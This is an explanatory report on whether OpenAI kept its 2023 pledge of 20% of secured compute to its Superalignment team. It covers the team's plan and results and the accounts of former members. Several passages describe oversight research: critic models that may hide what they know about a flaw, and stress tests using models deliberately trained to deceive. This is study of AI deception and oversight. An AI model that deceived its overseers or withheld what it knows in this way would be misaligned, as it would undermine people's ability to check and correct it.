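# OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its secured compute to superintelligence alignment, and whether it was kept

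## The July 2023 announcement and why it offered compute

In July 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised 20% of the computing capacity it had secured so far to research on how to keep AI systems far smarter than people under human control. It created the Superalignment team to do this research, then dissolved it in May 2024. People disagree about whether OpenAI kept the promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI has maintained that the pledge covered "safety efforts across the entire company", but users of the social network X disputed this in a note preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024).

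Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and it can be measured in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit the huge number of multiplications inside a neural network. A language model such as GPT-4 uses compute during training, when the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, and again every time somebody runs it. OpenAI got much of its compute from other companies. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Microsoft had supplied it with billions of dollars' worth of cloud computing since 2019. A GPU running one team's experiment is unavailable to every other team, so a company that offers compute to one kind of research has to do less of something else or buy more chips.

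Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The usual method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, gave the example of a model that writes a large and complicated program. Reviewers will miss some of the bugs, so training teaches the model to avoid only the bugs that reviewers find. A model could even learn which security holes go unnoticed. The problem gets worse as models improve, and is worst with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans.

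### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), a short post published on 5 July by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with contributions from Leopold Aschenbrenner and other team members. Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and the post described the new team as his core research focus. He would lead it with Leike, who had come from DeepMind in 2021. Leike and Sutskever wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that nobody had a way of steering it. They used "superintelligence" rather than "artificial general intelligence", the more common name for AI with broad human-like competence, to stress a much higher level of capability.

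OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years, by mid-2027. According to a footnote in the announcement, success would require not just a working method but also evidence and arguments that convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety.

The post states the pledge twice. The summary at the top says OpenAI is starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, Leike and Sutskever give a fuller version, which promises 20% of the compute "we've secured to date over the next four years" and names the purpose as solving superintelligence alignment. In the next sentence, they call the Superalignment team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" and add that many other teams should contribute. The wording leaves several things open, including whether the compute was meant for the Superalignment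 team or for work on the problem generally.

According to the post, the new work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to deal with problems such as misuse, bias and disinformation. Leike explained the division to Daniel Filan (2023) in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview published three weeks after the announcement. The old alignment team had two halves. The "practical alignment" half worked on OpenAI's current models, and after ChatGPT's success that work spread to other teams and grew to involve probably more than a hundred people. The "scalable alignment" half worked on problems that did not exist yet. It became the core of the Superalignment team, which had about 20 members in July 2023. Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of the year and thought the team was unlikely ever to exceed a hundred.

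### The research plan and where the compute would go

OpenAI pledged a fifth of its secured compute to a team of that size because the plan was to have AI do most of the research.

Leike told Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that summer, that perhaps no human alive could work out how to align a superintelligence. He thought it would be enough to solve an easier problem, which was to align an AI system roughly as capable as the people then doing alignment research, well enough to trust its work. Many copies of that system would then work on aligning the next, somewhat more capable system, which would help with the one after it, and so on. Leike expected models that could do machine learning research to come along without the team's help, so the team's job was to make sure that such a model was really helping and was not passing off flawed or self-serving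 results as sound research.

The hope was that AI would greatly increase how much research people could do. Suppose the tasks in a research project all take about the same time. If AI does 99% of them and people do the rest, the same people can complete a hundred times as much research. If AI does 99.9%, they can complete a thousand times as much. A lab can expand this AI workforce by buying more GPUs.

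The announcement breaks the work of aligning the automated researcher into three steps, each with its own call on compute.

The main idea for getting a training signal on work that people cannot judge unaided is scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people evaluate AI. For example, one model writes a program, a second writes a critique of it, and a person decides whether the critique is right. This makes the person's task easier, because confirming a bug takes less skill than finding it. OpenAI had already tried this on text summaries, and Leike reported that people who saw a model's critiques found 50% more flaws than people who did not. More compute improves oversight fairly directly, because developers can have the model write many critiques and keep the best.

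Filan raised the worry that the critic might learn to write critiques that merely sound good. Leike proposed measuring this. Researchers plant a flaw in a correct answer, train one version of a model to tell the two answers apart, and ask another version to criticise the flawed one. If the first detects the flaw far more often than the second mentions it, the model has information about the flaw that its critique leaves out. Researchers can track the gap between these two rates, though Leike granted that this does not guarantee the truth.

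The same step includes research on generalisation, meaning how a model behaves in cases nobody has supervised. The team was splitting sets of test questions into easy ones, which a small model got right, and hard ones. It would then train a large model on only the easy questions and test it on the hard ones.

**Validation.** A model trained against a test learns to pass it, so the team wanted separate methods, kept out of training, to check whether the first step had worked. These included an automated search for bad behaviour and automated interpretability, in which one model inspects another's internals. OpenAI had recently had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Most of the explanations were poor. Leike told Wiblin that the same could in theory be done to GPT-4, but that it would be very expensive and not worth doing until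 the explanations improved. This is the clearest of his examples of how a working method could use a lot of compute, because it covers every part of a model and so needs more compute for larger models.

**Stress tests.** Finally, the team would train models to deceive and see whether its methods caught them. Each test would require training another model. The models would have a harmless goal, such as running a line of code that does nothing, so that any that succeeded would do no damage.

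Running the automated researcher, which comes after the three steps, takes the most compute. Leike told Wiblin that one would want to use a "fucktonne" of compute at that stage.

Very little of this was ready to use in July 2023. Leike said that no existing technique was fit to run at scale, and that the team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not clever enough to be useful. He told Filan that the team expected, roughly, to have a good idea after two years of which techniques would align the automated researcher, to have mostly built the researcher after three, and to have it work on superintelligence in the fourth. On that schedule, the team would have spent the early years on experiments to find out what was worth scaling up, and would have used the most compute late in the project.

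Leike explained that OpenAI promised the compute at the start because the team's strategy depended on it. The team was betting that it could "turn compute into alignment", which made sense only if the compute would be available once the methods worked. The commitment gave the team that assurance. He said that OpenAI chose 20% because it wanted a number large enough to show it was serious. A much larger one would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could realistically spare it, since the company still meant to train leading models of its own. The figure was therefore a judgement about credibility and competing needs. Leike did not present it as an estimate of how much compute the research would need, and said that the team might need much less or a lot more.

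### How people took it

Leike was the pledge's most enthusiastic advocate. On Twitter he called it "the largest investment in alignment ever made" and said it was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research in total. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) repeated both remarks the next day. Leike was more careful with Filan, saying it was "plausible" that the sum exceeded all other investments combined. He told Wiblin that the pledge was far more than a threefold increase on what OpenAI had been spending on alignment, and that nobody had forced the company to make it. These comparisons may well have been right, but OpenAI never published the amount of compute it had secured, so readers had to take Leike's word for them. He had seen the figures, but he was also trying to hire people.

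Wiblin relayed a sceptical listener's question to Leike, asking whether 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured so far might end up small compared with what it would have later, since its compute was growing every year. Leike replied that the 20% was a share of all the compute OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered, which was a great deal. He thought the pledge should be compared with other spending on alignment, not with OpenAI's spending on making models more capable. He was also confident that the team would get more compute if it had a good plan for using it.

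Much of the coverage lost that distinction between compute already secured and compute still to come, so many people remember a bigger pledge than OpenAI made. The Decoder's *Superalignment* kept the distinction, with "20% of today's secured computing power". The Reuters story *ChatGPT maker's mission to prevent AI from 'going rogue'*, in the South China Morning Post, kept the word "secured" in its text but had "a fifth of OpenAI's compute power" in its headline. SiliconANGLE strayed furthest, reporting that the team would receive 20% of the compute available to OpenAI over the following four years, potentially far more than OpenAI had pledged. Specialists were no more exact. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute", and Wiblin's own introduction to the interview referred to "over 20%" of the company's computational resources.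 A year later, TIME's *Jan Leike* still referred to 20% of OpenAI's "total computing resources".

People who followed alignment closely generally liked the compute pledge more than the research plan. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) noted that the pledge did not cover future compute but still called the amount "far in excess of anyone's expectations". He was deeply sceptical about the research. He argued that an AI that can do alignment research at a human level can also do research on making AI more capable, so the first step of the plan creates the kind of system that the plan is supposed to make safe. He also expected errors to build up as each system aligned the next, as in a game of telephone. Connor Leahy, an AI safety advocate quoted by Reuters, objected that the first human-level system could run amok before anyone got it to work on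 safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, asked how the team would know if it was failing. Leike said that they would watch the data, including how well the alignment of GPT-5 went. Mowshowitz didn't think this would help, because success with GPT-5 might be weak evidence about aligning a superintelligence.

None of these objections concerned the compute, which was a large part of the attraction for potential recruits. Much of the announcement was a job advertisement. OpenAI told people who had succeeded in machine learning but had never worked on alignment that this was the time to switch. Such people could earn well elsewhere and were used to running large experiments. Mowshowitz advised readers to consider a new British government taskforce first, but he thought the OpenAI team was an excellent chance for people then working on AI capabilities, since they would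 give up neither pay nor resources. He considered the compute a further reason to join for anyone whose ideas needed a lot of it.

The pledge suggested to the wider field that a leading company now took the problem seriously enough to give up compute it badly wanted for other uses. Wiblin introduced the project as the best-resourced attempt anywhere to align superintelligent AI. Such a pledge is persuasive because it is expensive, but the company bears the expense only when it hands over the GPUs, and the people who joined in 2023 had to decide before then.

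## How much compute was promised, over what period and for whom

The number of GPUs OpenAI owed depends on what the 20% was a share of (the baseline), when OpenAI had to hand it over, and whose work counted. Leike and Sutskever were fairly clear about the baseline and vague about whose work counted, and they said almost nothing about the timing. In the worked example below, the largest reading of the pledge is forty times the smallest.

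### The baseline

OpenAI used the words "secured to date" in both versions of the pledge, referring to the compute it had arranged by 5 July 2023. Leike also limited the promise to compute already arranged when he restated it. He told Filan that the company was committing 20% of "the compute secured so far", and on Twitter he wrote "20% of its compute to date".

The wider reading, that OpenAI owed a fifth of all the compute it acquired until 2027, rests mainly on the placement of one phrase. In the fuller version of the pledge, "over the next four years" comes straight after "secured to date". Leike and Sutskever presumably meant that OpenAI would dedicate the compute over four years, since compute secured "to date" could not include compute arranged later. But the phrase is easily misread as applying to "secured". The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI would dedicate a fifth of the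 compute "it has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a pledge about future supply. Engadget's *OpenAI is forming a team to rein in superintelligent AI* avoided the ambiguity by describing it as "currently secured compute power".

On the forum LessWrong that July, a commenter on *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* rejected Mowshowitz's view that the pledge left out future compute. The commenter wrote that it surely meant "20% of all the compute OpenAI will have for the next four years", unless OpenAI ended up with more than it was then projecting, and asked whether that counted as forward-looking.

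The commenter could have been right about the amount of compute even though Mowshowitz was right about the wording. If OpenAI had already contracted for all the compute it expected to use until 2027, then its secured compute was the same as its next four years of compute, and the two would differ only if it later bought more than it had planned. Whether it had done so depended on its contracts, which it had not published.

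OpenAI's later disclosures make the commenter's reading unlikely. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote that OpenAI had relied on a single provider three years earlier and now used many. By 2026 its main suppliers were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI probably arranged the Oracle and CoreWeave capacity after making the pledge, so that capacity would fall outside the baseline. But some of the later supply was probably on order by July 2023, since Friar also wrote that securing compute takes commitments made years in advance.

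Leike came closest to defining "secured" when he told Wiblin that it included machines on order as well as those already available. The definition matters because a company can have a claim on a chip in several ways, and each gives a different baseline for the 20%.

The pledge makes sense only if rented machines count. OpenAI got its compute from a single cloud provider in 2023, so it is unlikely to have owned much. In 2026, Epoch AI reported that cloud companies owned virtually all the capacity OpenAI used, and Friar described the company's policy as "partnering rather than owning".

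The amount of compute secured by a rental contract, however, also depends on how long the contract runs. Suppose OpenAI had rented enough chips to supply 100 units of compute a year, and the contract had four years left. Its secured compute could be described as 100 units a year or as 400 units in total. A fifth would then be 20 units a year or 80 units in total, which is the same amount over four years. If the contract had only one year left, OpenAI would have secured 100 units in total, and a fifth of that would be 20 units.

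The size of the pledge also depends on whether the baseline includes machines that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year running in July 2023 and another 200 on order, a fifth would be 20 units without the orders and 60 with them. Leike's definition includes the orders, so it gives 60. Under that definition, OpenAI could not have handed over the whole share that summer, because some of the machines had not arrived.

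Leike's definition does not settle some harder cases. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own customers. Epoch AI estimates that this may use up to about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet, and notes that OpenAI may not be able to move those machines to research. It would be odd to call them secured. Friar describes contracts that commit money in stages as demand appears. If OpenAI had an option in July 2023 to rent more machines later, it is unclear whether the 20% covered those machines.

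Leike's definition was generous in one respect, because "everything we have access to" includes the chips used to run ChatGPT for its users. If half of a 100-unit supply was serving customers, a pledge of 20 units would take 40% of what was left for research.

### The schedule

The schedule is much less clear than the baseline. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation (Kahn, 2024), quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said there were never any clear metrics for calculating the 20%. According to this source, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or an uneven split, such as 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk of the commitment in the fourth.

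This example assumes a supply of 100 units a year in July 2023 and, for now, no growth. At 20% a year, alignment gets 20 units annually and 80 over the four years. At 5%, it gets 5 units annually and 20 in total. If the uneven split also adds up to 20, alignment gets 3 to 6 units in total over the first three years and 14 to 17 in the fourth.

Most people would probably read the announcement as promising 20% a year. Dedicating a fifth of one's machines to something normally means setting them aside for it, and "over the next four years" would then be how long they stay set aside. The shorter version of the pledge, which gives no time period, also sounds like a promise to reserve machines.

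Leike often talked about the compute as an amount to be used up, which gives some support to the 5% version. His Twitter announcement invited people to help work out "how to best spend this compute". When Wiblin asked what would happen if the team used up its 20%, Leike talked about asking for more and didn't object that a standing share of the machines cannot run out. This is weak evidence, since people speak loosely in interviews, but it fits a fixed total better than a permanent fifth of the machines.

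An uneven allocation over the four years matches the research plan, which put the heaviest use of compute late in that period. A team of about 20 people might also have struggled to use a fifth of OpenAI's compute well in its first months.

The drawback of a late schedule is that GPU time cannot be stored. If the team does not use its share of a GPU this month, another team will use it or the machine will stand idle, and the team cannot recover that time in 2027. Under a late schedule, OpenAI would have used most of the 2023 compute for other things and given the alignment researchers their share later, on newer machines. The team would have depended on OpenAI to provide that share, with no agreed dates.

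OpenAI's ordinary budgeting made this worse. Kahn reports that the company reassessed its compute allocations every quarter, so a four-year pledge required sixteen separate decisions. In the example, a team expecting 20 units a year would ask for 5 each quarter, an executive who had 5 a year in mind would offer 1.25, and both could say they were following the announcement.

### What growth does to the pledge

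So far the example has kept OpenAI's compute supply at 100 units a year, but the real supply was growing very quickly. Assuming that it triples every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, shows how far apart the readings move. The late schedule in the table assumes 2 units in each of the first three years.

| Year of the pledge | OpenAI's total supply | 20% of the 2023 supply each year | 5% of the 2023 supply each year | Late schedule | 20% of all compute |
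|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| Second | 300 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 60 |
| Third | 900 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 180 |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 20 | 5 | 14 | 540 |
| Four years together | 4,000 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 800 |

If the company's compute starts at 100 units a year and triples annually, a fixed 20 units a year is 20% of its compute in the first year, 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. Over the four years, that totals 80 units, or 2% of all compute. Setting aside 5% of the first year's compute each year would total 20 units, or 0.5%. A fifth of all compute over the period would be 800 units.

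In the first year, a fixed 20 units and a fifth of all compute are the same amount. Someone who joined the team in 2023 expecting the larger pledge would therefore have had no reason to notice the mistake, even if OpenAI had delivered the 20 units in full. Because the company's supply grows, delivering compute later also takes up a smaller share of that supply. Fourteen units would be 14% of it in the first year but about half a percent in the fourth.

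The illustrative rate is close to the real one. Friar puts OpenAI's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, measured by the electrical power of the data centres it uses. A fifth of the 2023 figure, 40 megawatts, would have been 6.7% of OpenAI's capacity in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025, almost exactly as in the table. There is no final figure yet for the pledge's fourth year, which runs to July 2027, but according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

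Forty megawatts would run roughly 28,000 H100 chips, or a larger number of the older A100s, which is a lot of hardware for a small research team. The H100 was one of Nvidia's main AI chips of the period, and Epoch AI's figures imply that each accounts for about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding computer equipment. This estimate is only a rough guide to what OpenAI owed, because Epoch AI takes the 0.2 gigawatts to be the capacity at the end of 2023. OpenAI probably had less than that running in July, but Leike's baseline also included machines on order.

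Electrical power also understates the growth, since newer chips do more calculations per watt. Epoch AI therefore measures OpenAI's fleet by the number of H100s that could do the same work, which it estimates at about 384,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million a year later, a rise of 4.5 times. Its estimates based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing are 506,000 and 1.64 million, a rise of 3.2 times. All four estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the growth at around four times a year across 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a fixed 20 units would be 0.3% of OpenAI's compute in the fourth year, and a fifth of all compute over the four years would be 1,700 units.

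Leike and Sutskever did not say whether they were counting chips, chip-hours or calculations, and the difference matters more as chips improve. On Epoch AI's figures, a GB200, one of the Nvidia chips that succeeded the H100, does the work of about two and a half H100s. If OpenAI owed the team the work of 10,000 H100s, it could supply about 4,000 GB200s. If it owed 10,000 chips and supplied GB200s, the team would get two and a half times as much computing. The choice of unit hardly mattered in July 2023, but it would have mattered a good deal if most of the compute had been scheduled for 2026 or 2027.

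Leike told Wiblin to compare the pledge with other spending on alignment. That comparison is reasonable for experiments of a fixed size, because one that needs 20 units of compute can still go ahead when the rest of the company has 2,700. But the team also planned to test its methods on OpenAI's strongest models, and testing a larger model takes more compute. A fixed amount would therefore have allowed fewer of these tests each year as the models grew, unless OpenAI added to it, as Leike expected.

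### Who was to get the compute

Many readers assumed that the compute was for the Superalignment team. Kahn, for example, writes of a commitment to provide the team with 20%. In the short version of the pledge, "this effort" comes straight after the mention of a new team, so it most naturally means the team's effort. Leike also asked recruits to "join us" in deciding how to spend the compute, which also suggests that it was for the team.

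But in the longer version, OpenAI pledges the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment and says it expects "many teams to contribute, from developing new methods to scaling them up to deployment". Leike seems to have noticed the difference while speaking to Filan. He first said the compute was for "this effort", then corrected himself to "the effort of aligning superintelligence". When Wiblin suggested that the team might have more compute per person than almost anyone, Leike replied that this was the wrong way to think about it, because the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". For instance, his team might develop a method, and a team that was good at scaling things up might then use a lot of the compute to run it.

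This is the best-supported reading. Leike gave it within weeks of the announcement, when he was not in a dispute over the compute, and it was not in his interest as head of the team to say that other teams would share it. The sharing may have made little difference at first. In his example, other teams take over once a method works, and no method was ready in July 2023. Until one was, the Superalignment team would do most of the work on superintelligence alignment and use most of the compute.

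The announcement offers little support for OpenAI's later account that the pledge covered safety work across the company. In it, Leike and Sutskever distinguished the team's work from existing work on the safety of current models. Counting that existing work towards the 20% would also make the pledge smaller. If, for example, OpenAI was already using 15 of its 100 units of compute for the safety of current models, it could reach 20 by adding 5, an increase of a third. Leike spoke of far more than a threefold increase, which suggests that he was thinking of new compute.

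The strongest support for the broad account is that the two kinds of work were never sharply separated. Leike told Filan that the team's methods ought to help align GPT-5, and that the governance team's tests for dangerous capabilities were closely related to his own team's stress tests. If a product team used one of the Superalignment team's methods to train GPT-5, the compute would go into a commercial model but would also test a technique meant for superintelligence. OpenAI mentioned scaling methods "up to deployment" in its announcement, so it could reasonably have counted some of that compute. Counting the compute for a filter that stops ChatGPT from producing insults would have been much harder to justify.

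## What the team received, according to press reports and former members

The Superalignment team did most of OpenAI's work on superintelligence alignment, so its compute budget is the obvious place to look for the 20%, although other teams could in principle draw on the pledged compute. OpenAI has not published that budget. Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from people who worked on or near the team, most of whom spoke anonymously. They agree that the team never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but they differ on when the problems started.

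### How OpenAI handed out compute

According to Kahn, researchers with a new project between quarterly budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, meaning GPU capacity beyond their team's budget. The Superalignment team lasted a little over ten months, long enough for three or four budget rounds. Kahn's sources told him that the team got far less than 20% in those rounds and that senior people routinely turned down its flex requests.

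Bob McGrew, OpenAI's vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. The sources said that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Neither McGrew nor Murati responded to Kahn's requests for comment, so his article does not give their reasons.

Knowing those reasons would help, because nobody has said how other teams' requests fared. OpenAI was running ChatGPT for a fast-growing number of users and training new models, and McGrew may have been refusing almost everyone. The sources also did not say how many requests the team made or how large they were. But even equal treatment would be hard to reconcile with the pledge, because a team with a guaranteed share should not have had to compete for spare GPUs while it was still far below that share.

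The refusals probably hurt this team more than they would have hurt a team preparing a product. A team planning one large training run can budget for it months ahead. Leike's researchers were testing many ideas to see which were worth scaling up, and the result of one experiment often determines what the next one should be.

The team's repeated requests for more compute also suggest that it had experiments in mind that its budget would not cover. This makes it less likely that it used little compute simply because it was a small, new team with little to run. The requests don't show, however, that the team could have made good use of the full 20%.

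### How large the shortfall was

Kahn's article appeared on 21 May 2024, a few days after OpenAI broke up the team. His half a dozen sources, all anonymous, said the team never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. They were not referring to 20% of its later, much larger supply.

They did not say how much compute the team got. A researcher would know his own team's allocation fairly well but might have only a rough idea of the company's total, especially if it included machines on order. That uncertainty matters little if the team was getting a tenth of what it expected, but it matters more if OpenAI meant to provide only 5% a year, because a budget far below 20% could still be close to 5%.

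In April 2026 the New Yorker published a long investigation of OpenAI and Altman. According to a summary published the same day by the newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team got only around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. This second-hand account does not say what the percentage is a share of, what period it covers or how many people vouched for it. Tech Brew also describes the pledge as "a fifth of its computing power", without the limit to compute already secured, so its wording is a poor guide to what the 1% to 2% was measured against.

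The New Yorker drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic, a rival AI company. Amodei left OpenAI well before the pledge, so his notes can't be the source of the figure. Sutskever's memos could be, but Tech Brew does not link them to the figure.

Without a known baseline, the amount of compute the team received is uncertain by a factor of about two. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute a year in July 2023 and 200 by the following spring. A share of 1% to 2% would be 1 to 2 units a year based on the 2023 supply, or 2 to 4 based on the later supply. Both amounts are far below 20 units a year, which would be 20% of the 2023 supply.

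If the remark about old hardware is accurate and the percentage refers to chips rather than computing power, the shortfall could be worse than it appears. An A100 does about a third as many calculations per second as an H100 on the arithmetic most common in training. If half of a company's chips were A100s and half H100s, a team with 2% of the chips, all A100s, would have only 1% of the computing power. Older chips also make working with the largest models, which the team most wanted to test, slower and more awkward.

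The figure of 1% or 2% appears in both reports. One of the schedules that Kahn's source thought OpenAI might have had in mind began with 1% or 2% a year. The source offered this only as an illustration, but someone who knew that the team was getting 1% or 2% might well have chosen those numbers, and the same person might have spoken to the New Yorker.

### What people said under their own names

Leike is the most important named witness, because he ran the team and had seen the company's figures. In a thread on X on 17 May 2024, the day after his last day at OpenAI, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in recent months. "Sometimes we were struggling for compute", he wrote in the same passage, which CNN (2024) and others quoted, and the research was getting harder and harder to do.

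Leike's statement is milder than the one Kahn's sources made. He did not mention the 20% or accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise, and he said the team was short of compute "sometimes". A team can run short even when it is getting its full share. His posts confirm that compute was a problem, but the evidence for how large a problem it was comes from anonymous sources.

Compute was only part of his complaint. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quoted him as saying that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". If he was losing those arguments, that may help explain why he was also losing arguments about GPUs.

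Leopold Aschenbrenner went further, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortly after Leike left that the 20% commitment "was how a lot of people were recruited" and that there had been a decision not to keep it. Aschenbrenner had contributed to the July 2023 announcement and was on the team from the start until OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He granted that people could reasonably disagree about how much compute superalignment should get, but he objected that OpenAI had made the promise publicly, used it to hire people and then not kept it.

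Later in the same interview, Aschenbrenner described the failure a little differently. He said OpenAI had made the commitment because it recognised that something, such as a new product, would always seem more urgent than long-term safety research, and that in the end there always was something more urgent. This sounds more like a series of small decisions than a single decision to abandon the pledge. The quarterly budget would have made that easy, since OpenAI could put another project first for three months without cancelling a four-year promise. Aschenbrenner named no decision-maker and gave no date or amount, so his account doesn't show whether there was one decision or many.

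He had reasons to resent the company. OpenAI told employees that it had fired him for leaking. He said this referred to a document on safety planning that he had shared with three outside researchers, but he believed a major reason was a memo criticising OpenAI's security that he had shared with some board members. He also said that before he was fired, a lawyer asked him whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company. This is only his account, but if it is accurate, some people at OpenAI distrusted the team in the same months that it was asking for more compute.

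Two years later, some former staff testified under oath in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, in which Musk claimed that the company had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a separate OpenAI team studying readiness for advanced AI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more on commercial products. Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony does not mention the 20%. When a lawyer asked her about compute in general, she replied that commercial products needed it but that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Leike would presumably have disagreed, since his plan for alignment depended on large amounts of compute.

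According to Piedmont Exedra's account of Campbell's testimony, she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband the Superalignment team along with her own. News reports from May 2024 show that OpenAI had already disbanded the Superalignment team by then, so either her memory or the account appears to be wrong on this detail.

Sutskever also testified that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. In an earlier deposition for the same case, in October 2025, he said he left because he had "a big new vision", as reported in CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. That vision became his own company, Safe Superintelligence. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal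 jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but the verdict doesn't show how many GPUs the team got.

### When the shortage began

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's problems with compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever lost his influence by backing the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had no access to the team's work after that month, and denied suggestions in some press reports that he was still leading it remotely. They considered him the only person on the team with enough influence inside OpenAI to argue successfully for compute.

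One source disagreed with the others and said that the shortage had plagued the team from the start.

Leike's posts fit the majority's account better, since he wrote about "the past few months". So does Aschenbrenner's interview, in which he mentioned the compute commitment while describing the changes that followed the board crisis. But neither of them ruled out earlier problems, and the two accounts may be compatible. All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never came close to 20%, which includes the months when Sutskever was still there. They may disagree about when people began to feel the shortage.

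A team that expects 20 units of compute a year and gets 2 won't feel short until its experiments need more than 2. The Superalignment team was still hiring and testing ideas in the second half of 2023, so its need for compute probably grew over the winter. Someone working on an unusually demanding project could have reached the limit months before everyone else. This is a guess, but it would explain how people on good terms with one another could give different dates for when the shortage began.

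The explanation for why the pledge went wrong depends on when the serious shortage began. If it began in November, the team's compute depended on Sutskever's standing in the company, and OpenAI had no procedure to protect the team once he was gone. If the shortage was there from the beginning, Sutskever's fall can't have caused it, and the team failed to get what it needed even with a co-founder leading it.

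### The research the team finished

The team's best-known paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by Collin Burns and colleagues, came out in December 2023. They studied whether a powerful model can learn the right behaviour from a less capable supervisor, as people would be to a superintelligence. Because no superintelligence was available to test, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

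The researchers first trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, on questions with correct answers. They then had it answer new questions, and it made many mistakes. Finally, they trained GPT-4 on the small model's answers, mistakes included, and tested how well it did. If GPT-4 only learned to imitate the small model, it would do no better than that model. For comparison, the researchers also trained GPT-4 on the correct answers to see how well it could do without the small model's mistakes.

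They measured success by how much of the performance gap between the two models GPT-4 recovered when it learned from the small model's flawed answers. Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right, and GPT-4 gets 90% after learning from correct answers. If GPT-4 gets 75% after learning from the small model, it has recovered half of the gap.

On a collection of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. When the researchers changed the training to also encourage GPT-4 to be confident in its own answers, including those that contradicted the teacher, it recovered nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which of ChatGPT's replies people would prefer, the strong model recovered only about 10%. This was discouraging because reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on that kind of prediction. On chess puzzles, a strong model gained almost nothing when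 its teacher was very weak.

Kahn describes these experiments as getting a weaker model to "control" a stronger one, which overstates the results. They show that a strong model trained by a weaker one can sometimes avoid the weaker one's errors. GPT-4 was not trying to deceive or resist anyone, as a superintelligence might.

The paper does not show that the team had enough compute. The experiments required access to GPT-4 and many short training runs, each using a tiny fraction of the compute used to create GPT-4. A team with a small share of OpenAI's machines could have run these experiments. Much of the work must also have taken place before the end of November, so the paper reveals little about conditions in 2024.

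One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute hindered the team's more ambitious ideas, but Kahn does not say what they were. The stress tests and automated interpretability in Leike's plan are likely candidates, since both needed more compute as the models grew. The automated researcher was not due until later, so a shortage in early 2024 would mainly have affected the experiments meant to show which methods were worth scaling up. The team probably lost time, and perhaps left some good ideas untested.

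### How the team ended

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike's followed within days. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. The team had grown more slowly than Leike predicted when he spoke to Filan.

OpenAI presented the change as a reorganisation, telling Bloomberg that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Engadget's *The OpenAI team tasked with protecting humanity is no more*. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) added that, according to the company, this had begun "weeks ago". If so, OpenAI was already moving the team's work elsewhere while Leike was still in charge. Some of the compute he was missing that spring may have gone to the teams taking over the work, though that would not explain the earlier refusals.

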